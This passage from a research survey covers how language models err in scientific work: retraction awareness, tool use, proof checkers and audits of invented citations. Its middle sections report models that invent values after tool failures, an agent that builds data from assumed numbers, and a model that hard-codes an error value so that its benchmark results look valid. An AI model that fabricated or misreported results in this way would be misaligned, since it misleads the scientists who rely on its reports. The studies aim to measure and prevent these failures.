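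Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three openly available models about 161 well-known retracted articles. The models worked offline, from the title and abstract. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted in 82 per cent of cases, Gemma 3 27B in 84 per cent and DeepSeek R1 72B in 88 per cent. When a model did identify a retraction, the reason it gave was often wrong, even when detailed.

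The models rarely made the opposite error. Among 34,070 articles that no journal had retracted, Thelwall found 55 false claims of retraction when the models read the full text and 28 when they read only the title and abstract. Both rates are below one in 600, so models are unlikely to dismiss sound work by wrongly calling it retracted. But the low rates are weak evidence that the models can tell which articles have been retracted, because a program that always answered "not retracted" would have made no false claims of retraction and missed all 161 retractions.

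These were high-profile cases that newspapers and other scientists have probably discussed. Models would probably do worse with an obscure retraction, or with one that came after their training ended. More training on the papers themselves would not help much, because their text does not show that the journal later withdrew them.

### Repairs

Thelwall concludes that models can hardly distinguish valid from retracted studies unless they are allowed to check online and actually do so. A literature system could run a second search to check the status of every paper before citing it. This is a simple database query that does not rely on the model's judgement. Thelwall tested the models offline, so the study does not measure how many retractions such a query would catch.

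Fan and colleagues recommend that models retrieve and read the underlying documents to address unsupported claims. Their comparison of checking programs suggests how much this could help. An older program, SAFE, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, and it agreed with human checkers on 81.8 per cent of judgements about content. Their own program, which opens full texts, agreed on 87.9 per cent. In about half of the cases where their program was right and SAFE was wrong, the extracts did not contain enough evidence.

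In one of these cases, the claim was about how leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts described only a general review of leptoquarks, but the full review discussed the decay and supported the claim. An answering model that sees only extracts faces the same difficulty, so it should also benefit from opening the paper. The comparison does not measure the size of that benefit, because it concerns checking claims rather than writing them.

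A developer could also run such a checker on a draft and remove the claims that fail. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims, 30 of them unsupported, and the checker classifies both kinds correctly 88 per cent of the time. The developer would remove about 26 unsupported claims and 8 supported ones. About 65 claims would remain, fewer than 4 of them unsupported, so the unsupported share would fall from 30 per cent to about 5.5 per cent.

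This calculation is only an illustration, since the checker may be worse at spotting one kind than the other. The search fees for ten answers came to about 11 US cents, and the whole procedure cost about a third as much as OpenAI's web search for the same task. A developer would still have to evaluate the finished answers with human readers or a different program, because a checker cannot reveal the errors it missed.

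## Tests with and without calculators, simulators, databases and proof checkers

A literature search can return only what someone has already written. Nobody has written down the answers to many scientific questions, because the answers depend on the particular numbers or molecule in the question. A model has to compute these answers itself or call a tool that does.

### Recalled and computed answers

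Thinking for longer will rarely help a model that can't recall a compound's melting point. An answer that must be computed, by contrast, can be worked out from the question. The model may know the procedure well but make mistakes in carrying it out. It produces each intermediate result as tokens, and one wrong digit makes the results after it wrong too. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time would complete a 10-step calculation correctly 99 per cent of the time, but a 600-step one only 55 per cent.

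Tools differ in how much of the work they take over. When a model writes code, it still chooses the formula and the numbers, and the computer does the arithmetic. A simulator also applies the physical laws, so the model only has to describe the system and its starting state. A database replaces recall, but the model must look up the right entry. For example, "xylene" names three compounds that melt at about −48, −25 and 13 °C, so a search for it can return the wrong melting point even if the database has no errors.

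cwagen points out in *Tool Use and "AI Scientists"* that a model usually reads a molecule as a line of text, from which it is hard to tell whether the molecule fits into a protein's pocket. A docking program places the molecule in the protein's three-dimensional structure and can show that it is too big, although it predicts poorly how strongly a molecule will bind. Claude can predict NMR shifts, which chemists use to identify molecules, about as accurately as some standard commercial software, but a dedicated program is cheaper to run and easier to improve. cwagen develops simulation tools for a living and admits to being biased, but the argument about cost would hold even if models never made a mistake in a calculation.

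### A pendulum with and without a simulator

Suppose someone asks for the period of a one-metre pendulum released at 90 degrees from the vertical. A model without tools might misapply the small-swing formula, 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *L* is the length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The square root of 1/9.81 is 0.3193, and multiplying by 2π gives 2.006 seconds.

A simulator doesn't need a formula for the period. It uses the law for the pendulum's angular acceleration, −(*g*/*L*) sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle from the vertical, and moves forward in steps of a thousandth of a second:

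1. At the start, *θ* is 1.5708 radians (90 degrees) and the speed is zero.
2. The sine of 90 degrees is 1, so the acceleration is −9.81 radians per second squared.
3. After one step, the speed is −0.00981 radians per second, and the angle has shrunk by about 0.00001 radians.
4. The program repeats the calculation with the new angle and speed until the pendulum hangs straight down.

This takes 592 steps, or 0.592 seconds. A full swing across and back takes four times as long, which is 2.37 seconds rather than 2.006. A computer does this almost instantly, whereas a model working in text would have to calculate hundreds of sines without a mistake. The model could instead recall the exact formula for large swings, but it would still have to evaluate the integral in that formula.

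The simulator corrects the answer only if the model gives it the right law. If the model writes *θ* in place of sin *θ*, the small-swing approximation, the program runs without an error message and returns 2.006 seconds. The same is true of larger simulators, such as those for the climate or an epidemic.

### Early methods and Google's negative result

In late 2022, two groups of researchers proposed methods, called Program of Thoughts and PAL, in which models write short programs instead of doing arithmetic in text. Other researchers soon added search engines and calculators. Many of these methods were few-shot, meaning that the prompt contained a few examples of tool calls, such as "Calculate(1 + 2)", and the model imitated them without further training.

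*Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) reports more than 340 experiments in which Google researchers tested such methods. They used Flan-PaLM, Flan-UL2 and GPT-3 on four sets of questions covering arithmetic and facts. In almost all settings, models with tools did no better than models without them. Tools also brought no significant improvement on questions about rare subjects or with difficult calculations, where they should help most. Some methods used up to ten times as many tokens as a direct answer.

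The Google team's results may be less favourable than earlier reports partly because the team gave the models without tools a fairer chance. Many tool methods make a model break a question into smaller ones, which can help even if no tool answers them. The team therefore included versions in which the model broke up the question and answered the smaller ones itself. Jacovi recommends that researchers also test the model without tools using a method that suits it, because the best method with a tool may not be the best without one.

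The models in these experiments had not been trained to call tools. Jacovi ends by noting that such training looked more promising, and developers have since made it a normal part of post-training. The result is therefore sound evidence about prompting older models with a few examples, but weak evidence about current models.

### Chemistry agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, usually by calling tools. Two of the first for chemistry were ChemCrow, which gave a model 18 tools, and Coscientist, which could also control equipment in a remote laboratory. *ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reports that ChemCrow was tested on only 14 tasks, most of them about making compounds, and Coscientist on six. These were enough to demonstrate what the agents could do, but too few to measure how much the tools helped.

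Yu and colleagues built a larger agent with 29 tools, including Python, a search of the chemical database PubChem, and neural networks that predict reaction products. They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and as part of the agent. Each specialised task had 50 questions, and the exam questions came from the chemistry sections of three widely used tests.

| Correct answers (%) | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
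|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its text code | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Find starting materials for a product | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| MMLU (school and college questions) | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| SciBench (college calculations) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| GPQA (graduate questions) | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

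Tools greatly improved the results on most of the specialised tasks. The two models also got almost identical scores with tools, presumably because their answers came mostly from the same tool. On the exams, tools lowered five of the six scores. The exception was Claude on SciBench, whose questions require calculation.

A chemist helped Yu and colleagues classify the GPT-4o agent's errors. On the specialised tasks, more than 99 per cent of 102 errors came from the tools, mainly the neural networks, which are often wrong. On the MMLU questions, more than 90 per cent of 64 errors were mistakes in reasoning. The agent typically chose a sensible method but misapplied a fact, overlooked part of the question, or picked the wrong option after a correct analysis.

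Yu and colleagues suggest that the model was overloaded because it had to choose tools and interpret their output as well as solve the problem, and that some of the output was confusing. They tested neither explanation. The agent also had to work in a fixed cycle of thought, tool call and result, so the comparison changed the model's way of working as well as its access to tools. This change may matter a great deal, because GPT-4o's MMLU score fell from 80.5 to 43.3 per cent when it ran inside ChemCrow, and access to a calculator or a search engine seems unlikely to have done so much harm by itself.

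Individual score differences are also uncertain, because the GPQA section had only 93 questions and a loss of 6 or 7 points is about six of them. But the losses are consistent, and small gains are the most to expect, because an exam question usually contains the data needed to answer it and a tool can't determine which principle applies. Newer models have even less room to improve. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the set from which Yu and colleagues took their graduate questions.

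### Tools that a model writes for itself

A fixed set of tools doesn't help with a calculation its designers did not foresee. *Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes Test-Time Tool Evolution, a system that writes its own tools as it works. It splits a problem into smaller operations and searches its library for a function that performs each one. If there is none, the model writes a Python function and the system tests it. Functions that pass go into the library in small pieces that can be reused on later problems. The library starts empty and holds at most 500 functions.

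The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of science problems.

| Method | SciBench | SciEval | SciEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 27 | 18 | 33 |
| Writing a program | 31 | 21 | 36 |
| CheMatAgent, with a fixed set of tools | 34 | 23 | 56 |
| Test-Time Tool Evolution | 45 | 30 | 62 |

Having the model write a program, as in the methods of 2022, raised scores only 3 or 4 points above plain reasoning, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle for this model. On SciBench, the new system added another 14 points, probably because it split up the problem and tested each piece of code.

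Lu, Kong and colleagues created SciEvo and its library with the same system, so the results on the other two sets are better evidence. They also required numerical answers to match to within one part in 100,000. If the answer key gave the pendulum's period as 2.36784 seconds, a reply of 2.37 would fail. Some of the gain may therefore come from reporting more digits.

In another experiment, the system began with tools for materials science and then had to solve problems in other fields. In chemistry, accuracy was 53.5 per cent without tools, 56.1 with the materials tools, and 59.5 once the system could add new ones. In physics, the figures were 53.5, 58.5 and 61.8 per cent. These gains are modest, and the system takes longer to answer than one that only selects existing tools.

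In biology, Anthropic reports an example in which Claude Mythos 5, using protein design tools without human help, matched or beat skilled people. This is strong evidence that a model can operate such tools well. It doesn't measure how much the tools contributed, because the model was compared with people rather than with the same model without tools.

### Expert exams with and without tools

Developers often report scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. R&D World (2026) collected results for four models from the developers' own documents. The last column shows the gain from tools divided by the percentage of questions the model failed without them.

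| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain as a share of failed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |

All four models did better with tools, unlike most models in the Google experiments. But more than four-fifths of the failures remained, perhaps because the questions required difficult reasoning or the answer key was wrong.

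The scores do not show which tool helped. The tools for Mythos Preview included web search, page downloads and code execution, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's test. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and used another model to check the transcripts for runs in which Mythos Preview had looked up answers. Without such precautions, a higher score with tools could mean only that the model had found the answers online.

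Scores with tools have risen further as models have improved. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.2 per cent for that model with tools, compared with 65.6 per cent for Fable 5.1. This gain of 8.6 points is about as large as the gain from tools for the models in the table.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean accepts only valid proofs, which makes it safe to use even a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some statement in one attempt out of 100. The checker can discard the 99 failures automatically, so a mathematician does not have to search through them for the correct proof. Lean also reports where a proof failed, and the model can use this information to repair that step.

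The largest example so far is the collection of 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026. They contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts, or roughly 325, came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Readers can verify those proofs without trusting the model or OpenAI. For the other 400 or so, someone has to check the argument by reading it. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but Lean would reject a formal proof in which a step depended on it.

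A person still has to check the formal statement, because a small omission can make a hard problem trivial. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced a proof that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, down from the previous best of 240. Someone might formalise this as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q* above *N* with *q* − *p* at most 186". This doesn't require *p* and *q* to be different, so Lean would accept a short proof that uses the same prime for both, giving a difference of zero. Euclid proved that there is always a prime above *N*.

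The statement has to require that *p* is smaller than *q*, not just that they differ. In Lean, subtraction of whole numbers normally stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and any two primes would satisfy the condition if *p* were the larger. A mathematician would notice these faults in one line, but similar faults are much easier to miss in a statement that relies on dozens of new definitions.

Lean does not check claims in a manuscript that fall outside the formal proof, such as whether the result is new, whether the introduction describes earlier work correctly or whether the references exist. It covers still less in the empirical sciences, where it could verify that the period of a pendulum follows from the law of motion, but not that friction was small enough in a given experiment for the law to apply.

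### Calls to tools that do not exist

Tools can also introduce new errors. A model may call a tool that the application doesn't have, just as it may cite a nonexistent paper. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) tested how often this happens with ten models and two kinds of interface. One interface restricts the model's calls to the listed tools. The other describes the tools in the prompt and passes on any call the model writes.

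With 600 prompts for each interface, the models called non-existent tools 3 times (0.5 per cent) when the interface enforced the list of available tools and 34 times (5.7 per cent) when it did not. Iyer designed the prompts to provoke such errors, so they should be rarer in ordinary use. Faulty calls of all kinds, including those with invented or invalid inputs, were more common. Without enforcement, the models made them in response to 13 to 57 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. Larger models were not reliably better, as Llama 3.1 had a rate of 55 per cent with 8 billion parameters and 57 per cent with 70 billion.

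An application can prevent invented calls by checking the tool's name and inputs against its list before running anything, but this doesn't catch a valid call to the wrong tool. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, counted how often models chose a wrong or unavailable tool, then replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name. The error rate rose from about 20 per cent to about 50 per cent for two small models, and from 3.9–8.6 per cent to 19.6–31.4 per cent for four recent, stronger models.

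The cause seems to be habit from training. When Qi and colleagues removed the list of tools altogether, models still tended to produce the same tool name again and again for a given question. Errors were most frequent where this tendency was strong and the actual list contradicted it. A laboratory that renames the functions of its database could therefore make a working assistant less reliable. Five existing remedies reduced errors with the original names but increased them after the change. (Qi and colleagues could also predict many of the errors from the models' hidden states.)

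### Wrong inputs

A valid call to the right tool can still contain the wrong input, such as the wrong isomer of xylene. To measure the effect of such errors, Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, let models write their first tool call and then secretly changed one input to another valid value, such as London to Manchester or one drug to a related drug. The tools were simulated weather, calendar, medical record and shopping services, so Gurram could calculate the correct answer to each task.

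Across 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, putting a wrong input into a tool call raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4 to 74.5 per cent. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose by 44.7 points. The starting rate was high partly because the test did not tell the models the names of the inputs that each tool expected. The experiment shows that models often fail to notice a wrong input, even though the result may name the wrong city, but it doesn't measure how often they choose a wrong input themselves.

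Other language models are poor at detecting the damage. Three of them judged the same answers and found a rise of only 2.5 points. They could compare each answer only with a description of the task, and an answer about Manchester's weather can look as reasonable as one about London's.

### False reports of what a tool returned

Some models report a result without having called the tool. This happened in 0 to 42.5 per cent of Gurram's runs, depending on the model, mainly because of a fault in the test software. The software let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same response, then accepted the answer without running the call. Developers can prevent much of this by stopping the model's output as soon as it requests a tool.

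A tool may also run and return nothing usable. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in this situation 688 times, for example by asking for a patient's latest haemoglobin value. An honest reply would say the tool had failed. In 14.1 per cent of cases, the model instead stated a value that the result did not support or, rarely, gave a false reason for not answering.

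False reports depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its own failure. The model never gave a false report when the tool returned an error message, but the rate averaged about 19 per cent when the tool returned "ok" with an unusable result. The rate was highest, at 45.3 per cent, when the tool had replaced the value with the word "REDACTED". Sethi and colleagues counted as false reports both invented numbers and replies that repeated the unusable text as if it were the value. A scientist would immediately spot the error in "the value is REDACTED", but not in a plausible invented haemoglobin level.

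Sethi and colleagues reduced the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent by telling the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether retrieval had succeeded or failed. Instructions that only told it to verify the result reduced the rate less, to 4.5 and 6.5 per cent, perhaps because they gave the model no alternative to answering. Because every result in the test was unusable, the test can't show whether the extra line also makes a model reject good results.

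Errors remain even when the tool returns the right information. Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, collected 9,163 answers that four small open models wrote after reading a tool's output, and classified 2,155 of them as hallucinated. About one in seven of these contradicted the output. More often, the answer added unsupported material, offered to do something that no available tool could do, or left out information that the user needed. This report does not count an omission alone as a hallucination, which reduces the total to about 1,450.

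Such errors can be hard to find in the work of research agents, which may run for hours before writing a paper. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of published animal-feeding trials. The tool that fetched one source warned that the tables were unreadable images and that it could not estimate the numbers. The agent reconstructed them from assumed values, then calculated effect sizes and confidence intervals as if they were measurements. Such cases were rare in that study, but *MLR-Bench* (2025) found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80 per cent of the cases it inspected, according to *Beyond fabrication* (2026). That category is broader because it includes experiments that were invalid for reasons other than invented numbers.

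*gwBenchmarks* (2026) reports that on four gravitational-wave astronomy tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced programs that contained no real scientific model and hard-coded the error value. The benchmark's evaluation exposed this because it did not rely on the scores that agents reported. A reader who saw only the agent's summary would have had no reason to suspect this.

The wording of a tool's output can also mislead a model that reports it faithfully. In a case from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a research agent searched an archive that held 4,772 matching documents. The tool returned at most 20, under the heading "Found 20 document(s)", so the agent carried on as if there were no others. A second model that compared the answer with the tool's output would have found nothing wrong. The developer could have prevented the error with the heading "Showing 20 of 4,772".

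## Audits of published papers and of assistants in use

In the tests described so far, researchers chose the model, the questions and the tools. Scientists at work make these choices themselves and can correct a model's errors before publication, so published papers contain the errors they missed. Invented references are the easiest of these to count, because a program can search a database for a title without judging the science.

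Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three servers where authors post manuscripts before peer review (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

### How Zhao and colleagues count references that do not exist

Zhao and colleagues look for each reference by its title:

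1. A program looks up the title in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and tolerates small differences in wording. This step matches 95.1 per cent of references.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, removes entries that are probably not academic works, which leaves 2.33 per cent unmatched.
3. The researchers extract the remaining titles more carefully and repeat the lookup, which leaves 1.54 per cent.
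4. The program searches Google Scholar for the rest. It accepts a reference if it finds a matching record, or if several papers cite a work with the same title.

Some references that remain unmatched are real, because the databases lack some works and software misreads some titles. Such failures occurred before chatbots existed, at a rate that stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues use this rate as a baseline and count only the excess above it. If 0.5 per cent of references had been unmatched before 2023 and 0.9 per cent in 2025, they would attribute the 0.4-point difference to hallucination. They can estimate how many references are invented but cannot identify which ones.

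By August 2025, the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. That amounts to about 12,700 invented references that month. The estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 assumes that the trends continued until December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers checked a random tenth of the papers.

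The method misses references that combine a real title with false details. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes one with a real title and the correct conference. All the authors listed are prominent in the field, but none of them wrote the paper.

### Where invented references cluster

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10 per cent of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues think this pattern probably arises because models suggest a mixture of real and invented works, and authors accept some suggestions without checking them. A small group of authors submitting wholly fake bibliographies could not produce it.

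Rates of invented references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and in papers by single authors or small teams. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. Invented references that named real scholars tended to name prominent ones, with 69 per cent more publications than scholars named in comparable real references.

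Moderation and peer review removed only a minority of the invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had a high rate of invented references, 2.2 per cent in August 2025, but 78.8 per cent of all invented references still reached the site. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

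Reviewers may miss hallucinated citations because they look familiar. Joe Shockman, who runs the company Grounded AI, calls them "Frankenstein" citations because they often combine fragments of real publications, according to a *Nature* article excerpted by Longreads (2026).

### The audit in The Lancet

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, examined 2,471,758 open-access papers that entered PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. For every reference with a PMID, the number that identifies an article in the PubMed index, their software compared the reference with the article's record. If the two differed, it applied several filters, including a language model that set aside harmless differences such as shortened titles. It then searched four databases for the remaining titles. They counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of the databases,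 and as a reference error if it belonged to a different PMID.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. One paper in 277, or about 36 per 10,000, had at least one. This figure is lower because some papers had several. The papers had an average of 39 references with a PMID, so the rate for early 2026 corresponds to roughly one in 6,900 of the references checked.

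Three reviewers checked 500 entries to test the software and found that 91 per cent of the references it called fabricated really were. At that rate, about 360 of the 4,046 would be false alarms. The test did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed.

Review articles had a 57 per cent higher rate of fake references than other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Doctors' guidelines often draw on reviews, so these errors could affect treatment. But Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, told the Chinese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that reviews have longer reference lists. Their higher rate per paper therefore does not necessarily mean that a larger share of their references is fake.

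At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4 per cent of the affected papers. Many of these papers were recent, and their publishers may not have known about the problem.

### Why the two counts differ

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Preprints and journal articles, 2020 to August 2025 | Journal articles, January 2023 to February 2026 |
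| References checked | 111 million, by title | 97.1 million, by PMID and then by title |
| What counts as invented | Unmatched titles in excess of the rate before 2023 | Individual titles found in no database |
| Rate in PubMed Central | 0.27% of references (August 2025) | About 0.013% of references (last quarter of 2025) |

The two rates of invented references in PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years.

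The Lancet audit covered only references with a PMID, which probably explains much of the difference. An invented paper has no PMID, so a reference to it enters the audit only if it carries the PMID of a real article. A reader's comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that matching software used by publishers or PubMed Central often adds such a PMID by mistake. Most invented references may therefore be among the 28.5 million without a PMID, which Topaz and colleagues excluded because they were mainly to websites, books and other works outside PubMed.

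The estimate by Zhao and colleagues could also be too high, because the excess would include any increase in citations of real works that the databases lack. Unmatched references can mislead. *Testing Our Foundations* could confirm only 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated after a deliberately cautious manual check. The Lancet audit is therefore better evidence that particular references are fake, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues gives a better idea of the possible scale.

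Both groups found that the rise was steepest from mid-2024, and smaller audits also found an increase. At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, confirmed cases rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting.

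### Whether language models caused the rise

None of these researchers observed the papers being written. Zhao and colleagues estimated the use of language models from the wording of abstracts. Fields on arXiv with more signs of such use had more invented references, but the correlation was 0.44, so estimated use accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between fields.

Topaz and colleagues name two other possible causes: changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes, and the growth of paper mills, which are businesses that sell manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two authors appeared on 11 papers in 2025 that contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects. Invented references predate chatbots. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced one to papers dated 2019 and 2021.

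Still, a change in PubMed Central's indexing would not raise the rate on arXiv, and paper mills mainly sell publication in journals. Language models are the most likely main cause of an increase that appeared in all four collections at about the same time. Paper mills can use them too, so the two explanations overlap. But the audits do not show which models the authors used or whether those models could search.

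### Responses by journals and preprint servers

Editors disagree about what should happen to affected papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two medical journals, argue for retracting all of them. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. This would cover many cases, as 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references. The publisher Taylor & Francis returns manuscripts with suspect references to their authors, and usually rejects a manuscript if more than a small proportion of its references are suspect. The publisher PLOS does not automatically treat invented references as misconduct, because misconduct requires intent.

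One editor also emailed the scholars whose names appeared in the invented references. Sarah Richardson received one of these emails from the journal *Disability Studies Quarterly*, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

Preprint servers and conferences have begun to penalise hallucinated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) cites a *Nature* report that arXiv will ban researchers who use them. The paper also reports that the organisers of ACL 2026, a language-technology conference, found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks.

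Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review. Badalova and Mayr tested five free programs that could do this on 104 references, 33 faulty and 71 sound. RefChecker caught 32 of the faulty references but also flagged 36 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. At RefChecker's rate, an editor handling a paper with 40 sound references would have to examine about 20 false alarms. The test used only three documents, so the rate may differ for other papers, but publishers cannot use a program this unreliable to reject manuscripts without having a person check its results.

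### Audits of assistants that search

Researchers can also question assistants directly and check whether the sources support the answers. There is still little such evidence for science and medicine. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports that even the most advanced models frequently cite the wrong medical papers. Fan and colleagues similarly found many unsupported claims about medical guidelines, even with search.

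Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had four assistants, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3, write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation demands were associated with more invalid references, as in Naboulsi's experiment, while freer prompts produced more unsupported claims. The sample is small, however, and Davis and Mahmoud checked the references by looking them up in databases, a method that cannot detect content failures.

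In a better-known audit, published in the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers gave eight AI search engines excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the engines were wrong more than 60 per cent of the time and rarely admitted uncertainty. Some news publishers block these engines from reading their sites. Many scientific papers are behind paywalls, so assistants may have similar trouble with them, but the error rate for news cannot be assumed to apply to science.

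It may not apply to current assistants either. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compare language models, and the models had a median age of 474 days when the results appeared online. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated a 2023 study in which 55 per cent of ChatGPT's references were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented references, though some other recent models still did.

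### Why invented references rose as search became common

Search greatly reduces reference failures in tests, but invented references can still become more common in published papers. Their frequency also depends on how many references come from models and how many invented ones authors fail to remove. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose models supplied 0.5 per cent of all references in 2023, 40 per cent of those were invented, and authors missed half of the invented ones. Invented references would then make up 0.1 per cent of the total. If models supplied 8 per cent in 2025 and only 7 per cent of those were invented, the share would rise to 0.28 per cent with equally careful authors.

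Topaz and colleagues note that biomedical papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers written with early chatbots would have appeared in large numbers from mid-2024. This delay cannot explain why the rise on arXiv came equally late, because preprints usually appear within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assistants that search the web and compile references automatically may have contributed, but they have no data on which tools authors used. Neither study could show the effect of the newest models, because Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and Topaz and colleagues' data end in February 2026.

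Search can make an invented reference look real. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing number of these entries match no real publication. An assistant that searches for such a title may find the entry and take it as confirmation that the work exists. The fourth step of Zhao and colleagues' check has the same weakness, since it accepts a title that several papers cite.

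An author may also use a model that can search but does not. Topaz began his audit after a chatbot inserted a non-existent reference into a commentary he had asked it to polish. He studies AI and had checked the references, but he missed the fake one, and the journal's editor noticed it. A request to improve the wording does little to prompt a model to call a search tool, even when one is available.

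## Comparisons of never, always and self-chosen tool use

Requiring a model to search before every answer would prevent it from skipping useful searches, but would make every answer slower and more expensive, and some answers worse. Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving seven models the same questions with no tool, with a compulsory tool call, and with a tool they were free to choose whether to use.

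### What a search costs

Anthropic and OpenAI both charge developers $10 per 1,000 searches, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after the first 5,000 each month.

The developer also pays for the text that the search adds, which can cost more than this fee. In an example from Anthropic's guide, a request that searches once for Claude Shannon's birth date uses 6,039 input tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, this would cost about 6 cents, six times the search fee. With GPT-6 Luna, it would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The results also stay in the conversation, so the developer pays for them again at each later turn, though OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual price or less for text it has recently processed and stored.

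One question can set off several searches. Anthropic expects one to three for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. In *Gemini 3.x Search Grounding*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports that fewer than 500 prompts led to more than 5,000 searches. In *Heads up*, an OpenAI customer reports using the search tool 57 times at 3 cents each and expecting to pay $1.71, but being billed $4.41, the price of 147 searches. Both are individual complaints and may not reflect typical use.

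Calculator calls take almost no time by comparison. *EffGen* (2026), which describes software for running small models as agents, reports 0.07 milliseconds for a calculator call and 25 to 40 milliseconds for starting code in a protected environment.

### Delays and space

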